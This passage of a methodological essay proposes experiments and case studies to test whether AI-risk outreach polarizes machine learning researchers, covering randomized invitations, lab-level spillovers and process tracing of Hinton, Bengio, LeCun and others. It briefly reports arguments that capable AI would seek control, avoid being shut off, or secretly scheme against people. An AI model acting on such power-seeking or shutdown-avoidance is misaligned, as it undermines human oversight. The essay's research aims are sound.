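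Christopher Bail and colleagues published the other experiment in 2018. They recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter regularly, and paid a random selection of them to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians and commentators on the opposing side. Republicans became more conservative, by 0.11 to 0.59 standard deviations depending on how much attention they paid. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

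These experiments tested different kinds of messages, so their results should not be averaged into a general verdict on backfire. A technical paper about how a model misbehaved resembles the evidence that Guess and Coppock gave people, and there is little reason to expect it to harden anyone's views. An open letter from people a researcher sees as the other camp is more like the *Nature* endorsement, and months of arguments in her social media feed are more like Bail's experiment. If outreach did polarize researchers, open letters and social media arguments are more likely causes than technical papers, though none of these experiments had machine learning researchers as participants.

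### What reading alone leaves out

A researcher who reads four pages in her office can change her mind without anyone knowing, but when an open letter circulates, her colleagues can see whether she signed it. If she has publicly called it nonsense, agreeing with the next one would be embarrassing. An experimenter can imitate this public pressure a little by telling a random half of participants, with their consent, that their answers will appear under their names on a public website.

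Repetition is easier to reproduce. Most annoyance with outreach probably comes from the tenth argument rather than the first, especially if it is the same argument. The organisers could send some participants a new text about AI risk every week for two months and send others eight articles about computer chips. More people would drop out, but comparing how many did so in each group could help show whether the repeated messages annoyed them.

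Experimenters can also vary how much the argument threatens people's work. The same four-page message could end with a call for more funding for safety research or with a demand to stop training larger models. A researcher whose next grant depends on training larger models might accept the reasoning in the first version but find flaws in the same reasoning in the second.

Paying participants creates a different distortion. The payment gets sceptics to read to the end of a message when they would normally close the tab after the title, which could make outreach look more persuasive or more irritating than it is.

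No new experiment can measure the effect of the first warnings, either, because the placebo group has also lived through the letters of 2023 and everything since. If those letters made a third of the field more hostile to warnings about AI risk, those researchers may already be as hostile as they will get, and reading another four pages would appear to do no harm.

Group loyalty is the hardest thing to include in this design. When a letter comes out, researchers hear about it from the head of their lab, who has an opinion about it, and they discuss it with people whose respect they need. An experimenter who assigns texts to individuals either removes that influence or loses control of it when a participant tells a colleague in the placebo group what she read.

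## Randomly inviting researchers and whole labs to outreach events

Organisers can't make researchers attend a workshop on AI risk, but they can choose at random whom to invite. If the invited and uninvited groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the invitation or something it led to caused the difference. Statisticians call this an encouragement design. It can test outreach as researchers actually encounter it, with a speaker, hostile questions and arguments over dinner, which four pages of text can't reproduce.

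### From the invitation to the effect of attending

Suppose an organisation invites 1,000 randomly chosen researchers to a workshop and leaves another 1,000 uninvited. 40% of the invited researchers attend, as do 5% of the uninvited, who hear about it from friends. A month later, 230 of the invited researchers are dismissive of AI risk, compared with 216 of the uninvited.

The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in outcomes between everyone invited and everyone not invited, whether or not they came. Here it is 1.4 percentage points. This is the number an organiser needs to judge the effect of sending invitations, but it understates the workshop's effect on those who attend, because most invitees don't.

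The invitation raised attendance by 35 percentage points. If it changed opinions only by getting people into the room, that 35% of researchers must account for the whole difference:

> effect of attending = 1.4 / (0.40 − 0.05) = 4 percentage points

Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1996), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, worked out whose effect this is. It is the average for "compliers", the people who attend if invited and otherwise don't. An all-knowing observer would see the example like this:

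| Type of researcher | Number per 1,000 | Dismissive if not invited | Dismissive if invited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attends either way | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Attends only if invited | 350 | 35 | 49 |
| Never attends | 600 | 180 | 180 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 216 | 230 |

The workshop raises the dismissive share of compliers from 10% to 14%. Among invited researchers, 12.5% of those who attended are dismissive, compared with 30% of those who stayed away. Simply comparing these two groups would wrongly suggest that the workshop made researchers less dismissive.

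Organisers can't tell which uninvited researchers are compliers, but they can estimate how many compliers would be dismissive without the workshop. The 600 invited researchers who stay away would never attend, and 180 of them are dismissive. The 950 uninvited researchers who stay away include a similar group of 600 plus 350 compliers, and 215 of the 950 are dismissive. Subtracting 180 from 215 leaves about 35 dismissive compliers.

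A study of polarization needs the spread of compliers' opinions as well as their average. *Estimating outcome distributions for compliers in instrumental variable models* shows how to estimate both. The analyst can repeat the subtraction for every possible answer, not just "dismissive", to get the full distribution of compliers' opinions with and without the workshop. In a small sample, though, the subtraction can give impossible results, such as a negative number of compliers who put the risk at 20%.

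### When the invitation itself annoys people

The figure of 4 points depends on the assumption that an invitation has no effect on people whose attendance it doesn't change. Jones warns in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models* that this assumption is likely to be false in some common situations, and it could easily be false here. If irritation at the email makes just 2% of the researchers who never attend dismissive, the intention-to-treat effect rises from 1.4 to 2.6 points and the estimated effect of attending rises from 4 to 7.4 points, although the workshop itself is no more harmful.

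The calculation also assumes that the invitation doesn't put anyone off attending. A curious sceptic might have gone to the workshop on his own but refuse to go if he feels recruited. Angrist and colleagues point out that without these assumptions, the 4 points are only the invitation's effect on opinion divided by its effect on attendance. The intention-to-treat effect needs neither assumption, so it should be the main result.

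Organisers can avoid much of the trouble by holding a placebo event. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* describes an experiment that used automated phone calls to encourage some people to vote and others to recycle. The experimenters could then compare the people who picked up the phone in each group. An honest version for researchers would explain in the invitation that a random draw will assign each guest to a talk on AI risk or one on chip design. Everyone receives the same email, so the same kind of people turn up for both talks.

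Neither version measures how the event would affect researchers who never come. In the example, they are 60% of the total and the most dismissive group. Who the compliers are also depends on the invitation. A free dinner attracts different people than a personal note from a respected colleague, so two studies of the same workshop could find different effects and both be correct.

### Why 400 researchers are far too few

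With 200 people invited and 200 not, the standard error of the 1.4-point difference is about 4 points, or three times that difference. The standard error of the effect of attending is roughly the 4 points divided by the share of compliers, according to EGAP, or about 12 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −19 to +27 points, so the workshop could have done serious damage or worked very well.

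A study would need nearly 14,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 1.4 points. The groups together would include more people than AI Impacts invited to its 2024 survey.

A finer measure than "dismissive or not" would help. If the workshop shifted people who attended because they were invited by 0.25 standard deviations on a scale of concern, and an earlier questionnaire predicted everyone's later answers well, the study would need about 740 people per group. It would need 90 per group if everyone read a text that had the same effect. The two-talk design is also much more precise. If the organisers send the same 400 invitations and 160 people come, comparing the two audiences of 80 gives a standard error of about 5 points instead of 12.

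### What happens at lunch

A doctoral student might come back from the workshop and tell the others in her lab (here, a university research group, not a company such as OpenAI) that she found it convincing. One colleague might ask a fair question, another might mock the speaker, and the head of the lab might say he has already lived through three of these panics. By the end of lunch, people who didn't attend the workshop could have taken a side, and the student could have either dropped the subject or defended her view more fiercely than she meant to.

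Much of any polarization probably spreads through conversations between colleagues, such as jokes about a workshop over lunch. A study that randomizes individuals can miss this effect or get its direction wrong, because the uninvited people it uses for comparison hear those conversations too. Suppose 22% of researchers are dismissive of AI risk in labs where nobody was invited. In labs where half the members were invited, 20% of the invited are dismissive, but so are 26% of their uninvited colleagues, who only heard the jokes. Comparing these two groups would make the workshop appear to reduce dismissiveness by 6 points, when it actually raised the average slightly, from 22% to 23%.

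To catch this, the organisers first have to decide at random which labs receive any invitations, and then decide at random who gets them within those labs. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, analyse experiments of this kind. If p is the share of a lab that gets an invitation, then:

> total effect on the lab = p × (effect on invited members) + (1 − p) × (effect on uninvited members)

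Both effects are differences from the untouched labs, and the effect on uninvited members is the spillover. In the example, the effects are −2 and +4 points, so the total is +1 when p is one half.

The organisers can also vary p between labs, so that few members are invited in some and most are invited in others. If one person in ten comes back worried, colleagues may dismiss that person as eccentric, but they are less likely to dismiss eight in ten. If members who don't attend become more hostile when few of their colleagues go and more sympathetic when most do, organisers would do better to invite whole labs than to invite only the most sympathetic member of each.

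### How much forty labs can show

Members of a lab tend to think alike even before any outreach, partly because its head chose them. Ten answers from one lab therefore carry less information than ten answers from ten labs. When a study invites whole labs, the variance of its estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

> design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people per lab, and ρ is the share of the variance in opinion that lies between labs. For 40 labs of ten people with ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so the 400 researchers provide as much information as about 276 independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, they provide as much as about 143.

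Baird and colleagues show that experimenters who care equally about the effects on invited and uninvited members should invite half of each treated lab and leave between 41% and 50% of labs with no invitations. This share is large because the labs with no invitations serve as the comparison for both groups. With 40 labs and ρ = 0.05, about 18 labs should get no invitations.

By their formula, such a study has an 80% chance of detecting a spillover of about 0.39 standard deviations, or 0.23 with a good earlier questionnaire. Both would be large effects to expect from a lunch. Detecting a spillover of 0.1 would take around 215 labs, even with the questionnaire. Varying the share invited reduces precision further. In one of Baird and colleagues' examples, with 100 groups of ten, the standard errors of the average effects grow by 7% to 13% when the study also has to measure how the effects change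 with the share invited.

Randomly inviting whole labs also makes it possible to test whether outreach pushes labs apart. If colleagues influence one another, labs should differ by more than chance would produce, with nearly everyone in some labs worried about AI risk and nearly everyone in others unconvinced. Labs also differ because they recruit like-minded people, but this is equally true of uninvited labs. So if lab averages vary more among invited labs than among uninvited ones, outreach has pushed labs apart. This could happen even if opinion within each lab became more uniform. With 20 labs in each group, however, the test could reliably detect the change only if the standard deviation of the lab averages nearly doubled.

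### A benefits fair at a large university

The closest precedent, *The Role of Information and Social Interactions in Retirement Plan Decisions* (Duflo and Saez, 2003), measured people's behavior rather than their attitudes. Duflo and Saez studied an annual fair, open to all staff, where a university explained its employee benefits. They sorted 330 departments into groups of three by size and by how many staff already had the university's voluntary retirement plan, then randomly chose two from each group. In those 220 departments, they sent a letter to a random half of the staff who hadn't joined the plan, offering them $20 to come to the fair.

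| Staff not yet in the plan | Went to the fair | Joined within 4.5 months | Joined within 11 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Received the $20 offer | 28% | 4.5% | 8.9% |
| Their colleagues without an offer | 15% | 5.3% | 8.8% |
| Staff in untouched departments | 5% | 4.0% | 7.5% |

Staff who got no offer but whose colleagues did were three times as likely to attend as staff in departments where no one got an offer, and they joined the plan about as often as the people who got one. Without the departments where no one got an offer, Duflo and Saez would have compared enrolment rates of 8.9% and 8.8% and concluded that the offer had no effect on enrolment.

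Some of these numbers are less certain than others. The university didn't let them record the names of people who came without a letter, so they estimated that group's attendance from a raffle that about three-quarters of them entered. Under the most unfavourable assumption about the rest, the 15% and 5% become 11% and 9%. The difference in enrolment between treated and untouched departments is statistically significant after 4.5 months but just short of significance after 11.

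It is also unclear why the colleagues joined the plan. They may have learned about it from people who had been to the fair, or they may have gone themselves and got more out of it than people who came for $20. Payment may even have discouraged people from joining by convincing them that they were at the fair only for the money. Duflo and Saez suggest separating these explanations with an information session open only to selected employees. Organizers of an AI workshop could do the same by checking names at the door. Any change among uninvited colleagues would then have to come from what they heard at work.

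The retirement plan experiment is good evidence that inviting one person can change what their colleagues do. But joining a retirement plan is a private, mundane decision that doesn't embarrass anyone in front of colleagues, so the experiment provides no evidence that colleagues would divide into opposing groups over AI risk. A study of labs would have to measure attitudes directly.

### Why watching who follows whom is not enough

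Using existing data would be much cheaper. Researchers follow one another on social media, write papers together and argue in public, so an analyst could check whether people become hostile to concerns about AI risk after their friends do.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, explain the problem with a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? A child might truthfully answer yes because the friend's example would inspire him, because they became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because they would both be on a collapsing bridge.

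Suppose Ben mocks an open letter on Monday and his friend Ana mocks it on Thursday. They became friends years ago because both of them can't stand grand claims. People with this trait tend to mock such letters, but no survey has recorded who has it. Ben's mockery is a sign that he has the trait, and their friendship is a sign that Ana has it too. His Monday post therefore helps predict her Thursday post, even if she never read his and we already know her earlier opinions. Shalizi and Thomas prove that when a hidden trait affects both friendships and behaviour, observation alone can't separate influence from similarity without strong assumptions.

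Collecting more data about people helps only if it captures the relevant trait. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study that matched users of a messaging service on 46 characteristics to test whether friends had led them to adopt a new product. Some of the influence it found could still be similarity that those characteristics didn't capture. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) says that measuring every relevant trait is generally impossible unless researchers control the data collection and can collect extremely rich data. It adds that friends often share an environment. For example, two members of a lab may both change their minds because they tried the same new model that week.

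One-way ties can seem to show influence even when there is none. If Ana follows Ben but he doesn't follow her, influence should make his opinions predict hers better than hers predict his. But Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network without influence and found the same asymmetry, because the people being followed differed systematically from their followers.

Inviting Ben at random avoids these problems because it changes what he hears without changing who his friends are. If Ana's lab then becomes more hostile than labs the outreach didn't reach, by more than chance would explain, Ana and Ben's shared dislike of grand claims can't be the reason.

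### Lotteries, consent and leaks

It is easiest to start with a course that has more applicants than places. The organisers of the *Better Futures Fellowship*, a nine-week programme, report 2,361 applicants and over 1,000 participants across 11 rounds of various AI safety courses. Some of the applicants who didn't take part were probably unsuitable or changed their minds, but organisers could admit the strongest candidates, reject the unsuitable ones and draw lots for the rest. The application form can double as the earlier questionnaire. If applicants who lose the draw may apply again, the follow-up has to reach them before the next round starts. They will probably need to be paid to answer it, since they have little reason to help a course that turned them away.

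Lotteries also require fewer participants. If 90% of the winners attend and 5% of the losers find another way in, 85% of participants are compliers instead of 35%, and the study needs only about a sixth as many people to detect the same effect. But applicants, like the audience at Harvard, are already interested, so researchers can learn little about sceptics from a lottery. To study sceptics, organisers would have to invite people who never applied, for instance by drawing names from conference papers.

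Participants should know that they are in a study. Duflo and Saez told staff in their letter that a lottery had picked them and that economists were studying how the fair affected benefits choices, but didn't mention the retirement plan. The people running an AI study could tell researchers at the start that it tracks how opinions about AI change, and that some of them will get invitations to events about AI risk. As in the reading experiment, the full explanation can wait until the end. If the questionnaires come from a university and the invitations from the outreach organisation, fewer people will adjust their answers to please or annoy the hosts.

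Consent is harder to get properly when the study invites whole labs. A head of lab can allow the study to approach her group, but she can't consent for its members, and a student may not feel free to refuse her. Each member should decide separately, and the head shouldn't learn who answered or what they said. Members who aren't invited to the event also need to be asked for consent, because the study is partly about them.

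Baird and colleagues assume that effects stay inside each group, but labs share seminars, buildings and co-authors. If talk about the workshop reaches uninvited labs, it hides part of the workshop's effect, just as outreach to a lightly exposed subfield does. Duflo and Saez thought that contact between departments at their university was mainly among senior staff. If the same is true in machine learning, the talk would spread mainly through the heads of labs, whose opinions are the most influential.

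Organizers can check whether the outreach affected uninvited labs by comparing those that share a building or co-authors with an invited lab to those that don't. To limit such spillover, they can choose only one lab per university or randomize whole departments. But departments are bigger, which raises the design effect to 3.45 if each has 50 people and ρ is still 0.05.

### When everyone has already heard

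Some outreach is designed to spread widely. The *Field Building* page of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) notes that the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which CAIS organised, received worldwide coverage, including in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. A random draw could not have kept the statement from half of the world's machine learning labs. A bestselling book also reaches people who haven't read it, through reviews and colleagues with strong views about the title.

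Organisers can still randomise what they offer around such an event. In the week after a letter is published, they could invite a random half of the labs to a discussion with one of its signatories. For a book, they could post free copies to a random half. This would measure the added effect of the discussion or free copy on people who already know about the letter or book, but not the effect of the letter or book itself.

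## Tracing how individual researchers changed their minds

Researchers who lived through the spring of 2023 left dated emails, talks, interviews and posts. An analyst can use these to work out why a particular person changed their mind, even though it is too late to withhold that year's letters from a comparison group. Political scientists call this method process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of "diagnostic evidence" in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses.

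Before reading a researcher's emails, the analyst writes down what each explanation predicts about that person's history, because someone who has already read the emails can make almost any explanation fit them. Suppose a professor, Maria, took AI risk seriously in 2022 and was calling it nonsense by the end of 2023. If the pause letter put her off, she must have heard of it before she changed her mind, and her messages from that week should sound irritated. If a disappointing new model changed her mind, the analyst would expect her to have tried it first and complained about its mistakes.

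### Four tests for a clue

Collier sorts clues using four tests from a 1997 book by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. The examples here apply the tests to the claim that the pause letter made Maria hostile.

| Test | If the clue turns up | If it doesn't | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straw in the wind | Slight support | Slight doubt | She argued more on social media that spring |
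| Hoop | The claim survives | The claim is dead | She had heard of the letter before she turned hostile |
| Smoking gun | The claim is confirmed | Some doubt | She emailed a friend that the letter had ended her interest in AI safety |
| Doubly decisive | The claim is confirmed and its rivals are dead | The claim is dead | Her complete diary of what changed her views names the letter |

Few people keep complete diaries or explain their motives in emails, so the hoop test, which often needs only a date, is probably the most useful of the four for studying researchers. If Maria was already calling AI risk nonsense in a talk on 10 March 2023, a letter published on 22 March can't have turned her against it.

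### Turning clues into a probability

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, consider the four categories unnecessary because evidence always favours one explanation over another to some degree. They use Bayes' rule instead. For each clue, the analyst asks how surprising it would be if the letter had changed Maria's mind, and how surprising it would be if the model had.

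Say the analyst begins with even odds and finds three clues:

- In May 2023 Maria published a post explaining why she had stopped worrying. It discussed the new model's mistakes and didn't mention the letter. This is four times as likely if the model changed her mind, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the letter is 1/4.
- She left an AI safety reading group the week after the letter came out. This is twice as likely if the letter changed her mind, so the ratio is 2.
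- A year later she told an interviewer that the model's mistakes had convinced her. This is three times as likely if they really had, so the ratio is 1/3.

> odds that the letter changed her mind = 1 × 1/4 × 2 × 1/3 = 1/6

Odds of 1 to 6 are a probability of about 14%. A reader who started at 80% would end at 40%, and one who started at 20% would end at 4%. Fairfield and Charman suggest that analysts can report only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own starting odds.

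Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent under each explanation, and these aren't. Maria published her reasons in May, so she would probably have repeated them to the interviewer whether or not they were true. The third ratio has to take the post into account, and it may then be close to 1. If it is 1, the odds become 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, and the probability that the letter changed her mind is 33%, rather than the 14% that came from counting the same testimony twice.

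Two clues can also be stronger together than apart when they depend on each other. An undated note complaining about "that letter" is weak evidence, and so is a record that Maria wrote to a friend on 23 March. If the record shows that the note was the message she sent that day, the two together are much better evidence because they date her complaint.

Fairfield and Charman recommend measuring evidence in decibels, where every 10 decibels multiplies the odds by ten. They would call evidence decisive at about 30 decibels, or odds of 1,000 to 1. Maria's three clues amount to less than 8 decibels even if they are independent, so an analyst who reports "14%" has learned something about Maria but is far from knowing what happened.

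The alternatives also have to be specific. "Something other than the letter" could mean a disappointing model, or it could mean that Maria took a job in another city. Of these, only the new job would explain why she left the reading group, so that clue has a different ratio against each rival. Several causes can act together. Collier's 2019 addendum to his article credits Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations needn't exclude one another. Fairfield and Charman handle this by dividing the possibilities more finely. For Maria, these could be "mostly the letter", "both about equally" and "mostly the model".

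These ratios are all judgements, and Fairfield and Charman concede that the numbers are somewhat arbitrary. Other political scientists have questioned whether the method is worth the trouble, and *Understanding Bayesianism* (Charman, Fairfield and Bennett, 2021) defends it. Its main benefit in a dispute as heated as this one is that two analysts who disagree about Maria can find out which clue divides them.

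### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton met Nick Bostrom, the best-known advocate of the argument for AI risk, years before that argument seemed to trouble him. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes their conversation at a Royal Society conference. *Horikoshi among us today* (2015), a blog post, reproduces the passage. Hinton said that he didn't expect AI before 2070. He was still pessimistic, placing himself "in the camp that is hopeless" and expecting political systems to use AI for terror.

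In early May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he was leaving Google. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people, and now thought it was very close. *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* (Brown) gives Hinton's reasons. He thought GPT-4 was beginning to show common sense. He also thought that models knew perhaps a thousand times as much as a person, despite having far fewer connections than a brain, and that whatever one copy learned, all the others could know immediately.

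The dates and his reasons both suggest that new capabilities changed his mind. People who are persuaded by a conversation don't usually change their minds eight years later. The pause letter's influence is harder to rule out, because it appeared between GPT-4 and his announcement. In the week of the announcement, however, he called stopping AI development possibly rational but naive, so he at least didn't fully share the letter's outlook.

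Hinton predicted that an AI able to set its own subgoals would soon infer that more control helps with almost any goal. People in AI safety had been making that argument for years. He may have worked it out for himself, or he may have heard it long before and found it irrelevant until GPT-4. If he had heard it before, outreach helps explain what he worried about, although new capabilities explain when he became worried.

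Hinton may also not have changed his mind "suddenly". In an interview before he left Google, he was largely dismissive of apocalyptic scenarios and praised the company's caution, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*, a forum post. Fairfield and Charman advise treating testimony as "source S stated X", not as X. Hinton was a Google employee speaking in public about Google, so he had reasons to sound reassuring whatever he believed. His private opinion may have changed earlier, or more gradually, than his public statements did.

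### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, gave a much more detailed account in an August 2023 essay. *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* describes what he encountered and how he reacted.

| When | What he encountered | How he says he reacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | A draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* | Understood the danger intellectually, but still thought AI research was on a good path |
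| Late 2022 | ChatGPT | Looked for its failures, then grew more impressed within a month or two |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Saw clear progress in deliberate reasoning |
| Spring 2023 | The pause letter | Signed it, as his concern was already growing |
| Afterwards | More research on AI safety | Concluded that nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable |

Over the same months his forecast for human-level AI went from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

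Bengio read Russell's book closely enough to evaluate it before publication, then went on with his work as before. (In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he dates his interest in the topic back about a decade.) The book was a careful argument by a respected computer scientist, so it should have persuaded him if outreach alone were enough. His history therefore counts strongly against the idea that advocates talked him into worrying, but it doesn't show that they made no difference. He already knew Russell's argument when ChatGPT came out, and he reached his conclusion about control only after reading more of what safety researchers had written. Nobody can say whether the same models would have alarmed him if he had never heard the argument.

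All five rows of the table rely on one man's recollections, written months or years after the events, so they are much weaker evidence than five independent sources would be. One row is uncertain because TIME reports that he had a "visceral" reaction on encountering ChatGPT, while his own essay describes a sceptic looking for mistakes. In both accounts he took months to adjust, so the difference hardly affects the conclusion about capabilities, but it would matter to someone trying to date the change to a particular week.

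Press reports can be even less reliable. A BBC headline in May 2023 described Bengio as feeling "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told the BBC or anyone else that. *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, an item in the newsletter of Andrew Ng's company, reports that he did tell the BBC. An analyst who treated the headline and the newsletter as separate evidence would count one disputed quotation twice.

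### Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng

The best-known sceptics held their views long before the letters of 2023. In March 2015 Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, arguing that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. The claim that the 2023 letters turned either man into a sceptic therefore fails a hoop test.

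These dates don't rule out an effect from earlier outreach. Ng made his remark less than a year after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out and Elon Musk began recommending it. The Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that the book caused an immediate stir among academics and that some AI experts criticised Bostrom. But Khatchadourian's profile, *The Doomsday Invention*, gives a different reason for the dismissals of 2015. According to an extract posted on a discussion forum, many prominent researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction, not least because AI could barely guide a robot through opening a door.

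The reason a person gives for their view before an event helps predict how they should react to it. Someone who dismisses the risk because AI is too weak, as Bengio did when he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, should become more worried when AI gets much stronger. Someone who thinks that intelligence doesn't produce a desire for power, as LeCun does, has much less reason to change his mind when a model becomes more intelligent. The three prizewinners saw the same models and heard roughly the same warnings, and at least part of their split in 2023 could have been predicted from their earlier statements. This favours independent divergence, though three people is a very small sample, and all of them had careers and employers to think about.

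The letters could still have made LeCun more hostile. In June 2023 he told the BBC that it was "preposterously ridiculous" to think AI might threaten humanity, which is sharper than the title of his 2019 essay. But he was answering a journalist's question about a widely reported fear, and people answer live questions more bluntly than they write essays. To measure any change, an analyst would have to compare statements of the same kind, such as all of his conference talks, and have someone who doesn't know the dates rate how hostile they are.

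Quotations are easy to misread without context. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* lists LeCun among critics who call extinction percentages gut feelings. The same article quotes Hinton calling such numbers wild guesses and gut feelings, though he considers a 10% chance within a decade "not unreasonable". The phrase alone therefore doesn't show contempt for people who are worried.

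### Someone who became less worried

Unlike Hinton and Bengio, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner became more optimistic about AI risk. He explained in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) that he had come to think several standard arguments for the risk were unsound, especially the argument that ordinary training would tend to produce an AI that secretly schemes against people.

Counting this as backlash would be hasty. Turner also complained that activists were lobbying governments on the basis of bad arguments, but he gave this as a reason to worry about the errors, not as his reason for thinking the arguments were bad. He was also an insider who had studied the arguments for years. His history shows that close contact with the case for AI risk can eventually reduce someone's concern, but it is little evidence about a vision researcher who resents being lectured.

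In a clear case of backlash, a researcher who was open to the arguments would meet an advocate or read a letter and then turn hostile, and messages from the time would confirm the order of events. No prominent machine learning researcher seems to have left a public record like that. This is only weak evidence that backlash doesn't happen, because people who lose interest in a subject rarely publish an essay saying so.

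### Ninety-seven conversations

The researchers Vael Gates interviewed in February and March 2022 were much more ordinary. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of the 97 at random from authors who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main conferences, in 2021, and found the other five by recommendation. The invitation offered payment and described a study of how researchers perceive AI. It didn't mention AI safety, so it gave committed sceptics no special reason to refuse. But Gates recalls that the response rate was very low, which tilted the sample towards friendly people.

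Gates asked researchers what excited and worried them about AI, and whether and when very general AI would arrive, then presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. Anyone who traces opinions should expect this, because people think aloud, and a single quotation can make the same person seem to accept or reject an argument.

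Their most common objections were technical, such as that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work or that tests would catch it. Resentment of advocates was not among the main reasons they gave. This is only weak evidence against backlash as the source of their scepticism in 2022, because few people would tell a polite interviewer that they find advocates irritating.

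For the follow-up, Gates emailed 86 of the participants and 82 replied. Of those who replied, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said the interview had led them to do something new in their work.

About 60% of those who hadn't accepted the first argument reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of those who had called it valid. The interviews narrowed the split if the first group became more worried, but widened it if they became surer that the argument was wrong. The question allowed only a yes or no answer, so nobody knows which happened.

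Reported interest in AI safety was a poor guide to behaviour. During the interviews, 13 people said they might be interested in alignment research, usually with conditions. None of them later reported doing anything new because of the conversation. The 12 people who did had either said no to the idea or never given an answer.

Without a control group, we can't attribute the 51% to the interview. OpenAI unveiled DALL-E 2, an impressive image generator, in April 2022, and someone who had spent an hour discussing the future of AI in March might easily confuse the effects of the two when asked in July. Some may also have said yes to be kind. If 40% of people would report a lasting effect from an equally pleasant conversation about computer chips, the arguments account for only 11 points. Repeating the interviews, but having a random half of the participants discuss chips instead, would measure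 this, provided that the follow-up also asked which way people had moved.

### Chosen cases, false memories and flattering reasons

Hinton and Bengio are famous examples because they changed their minds, and because becoming more worried is more newsworthy than becoming less worried. If 20 well-known researchers had become more worried in 2023 and 40 had become less worried, but newspapers had covered ten of the first group and one of the second, readers would have seen ten researchers become more worried for every one who became less worried, when the true ratio was one to two.

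Choosing only researchers who changed their minds also leaves out those who had the same experiences and didn't. If 18 of 20 researchers who turned hostile had read the pause letter beforehand, that suggests the letter contributed. The evidence is much weaker if 17 of 20 researchers whose views stayed the same had read it too.

Memory is another weakness. People tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, or to remember a gradual change as a single dramatic moment. In Gates's data, nineteen people who told the interviewer that they hadn't changed their minds also answered the follow-up, and seven of them reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. They may have kept thinking about the conversation after it ended, or they may have misremembered how much it had affected them.

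Researchers may give reasons that flatter them. Scientists like to say that they followed the evidence, and a researcher who was actually swayed by friends would be tempted to say so too. If 90% of researchers persuaded by a new model would credit the model, and 60% of those persuaded by a colleague would also credit the model, then hearing a researcher give this explanation raises the probability that the model persuaded him only from 50% to 60%. Bengio acknowledges that confirmation and self-serving biases probably still affect his thinking. His admission that he looked the other way for years is more credible than most of what people write about themselves, because it is unflattering.

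An unflattering reason isn't always trustworthy, though. A sceptic who says annoying activists drove him away admits to something slightly irrational, but he also blames people he dislikes.

### Drawing cases at random

Drawing cases at random from a panel survey avoids the problem of handpicked cases. Suppose that over two years, 80 of a panel's 800 members became clearly more worried, 40 became clearly less worried and 680 hardly changed. The organisers could draw 20 people at random from each group and, with their permission, trace all 60 histories. To describe the whole panel, they would count each person who became more worried as four people, each who became less worried as two, and each who hardly changed as 34.

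For each researcher, one analyst would collect dated material, such as emails, lecture slides and old posts, before any interviews. Two other analysts would then assign likelihood ratios without seeing each other's numbers. The interviewer would also ask researchers to recall their first answers to the panel's questions. Those answers are on file, so comparing them with what each researcher remembers would show how far to trust the rest of that person's account.

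Gates's project has already done part of this work by accident. It has interview transcripts from 83 people who agreed to share them in anonymized form, all from before ChatGPT and the letters of 2023. If Gates still has their names and they agree to a second interview, an interviewer could ask what they remember believing in early 2022 and compare their answers with the transcripts. The sample would still lean towards friendly people, probably more so the second time.

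Sixty histories would give only rough percentages. If the analysts judged outreach to be the most likely reason that five of the 20 newly sceptical researchers changed their minds, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 9% to 49%, even if every judgement were correct.

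## What each result would imply for outreach and field-building

An organisation that runs workshops on AI risk has to decide whether to keep running them, change them or stop. A study of polarization is useful to the organisers only if some result would change that decision, so they should write down in advance what they would do after each possible result.

The first sentence of each table entry gives the most defensible interpretation of the result, and the second gives the change in practice it supports.

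| Design | Wider spread, with backlash | Wider spread, through uneven persuasion | No detectable effect | Convergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
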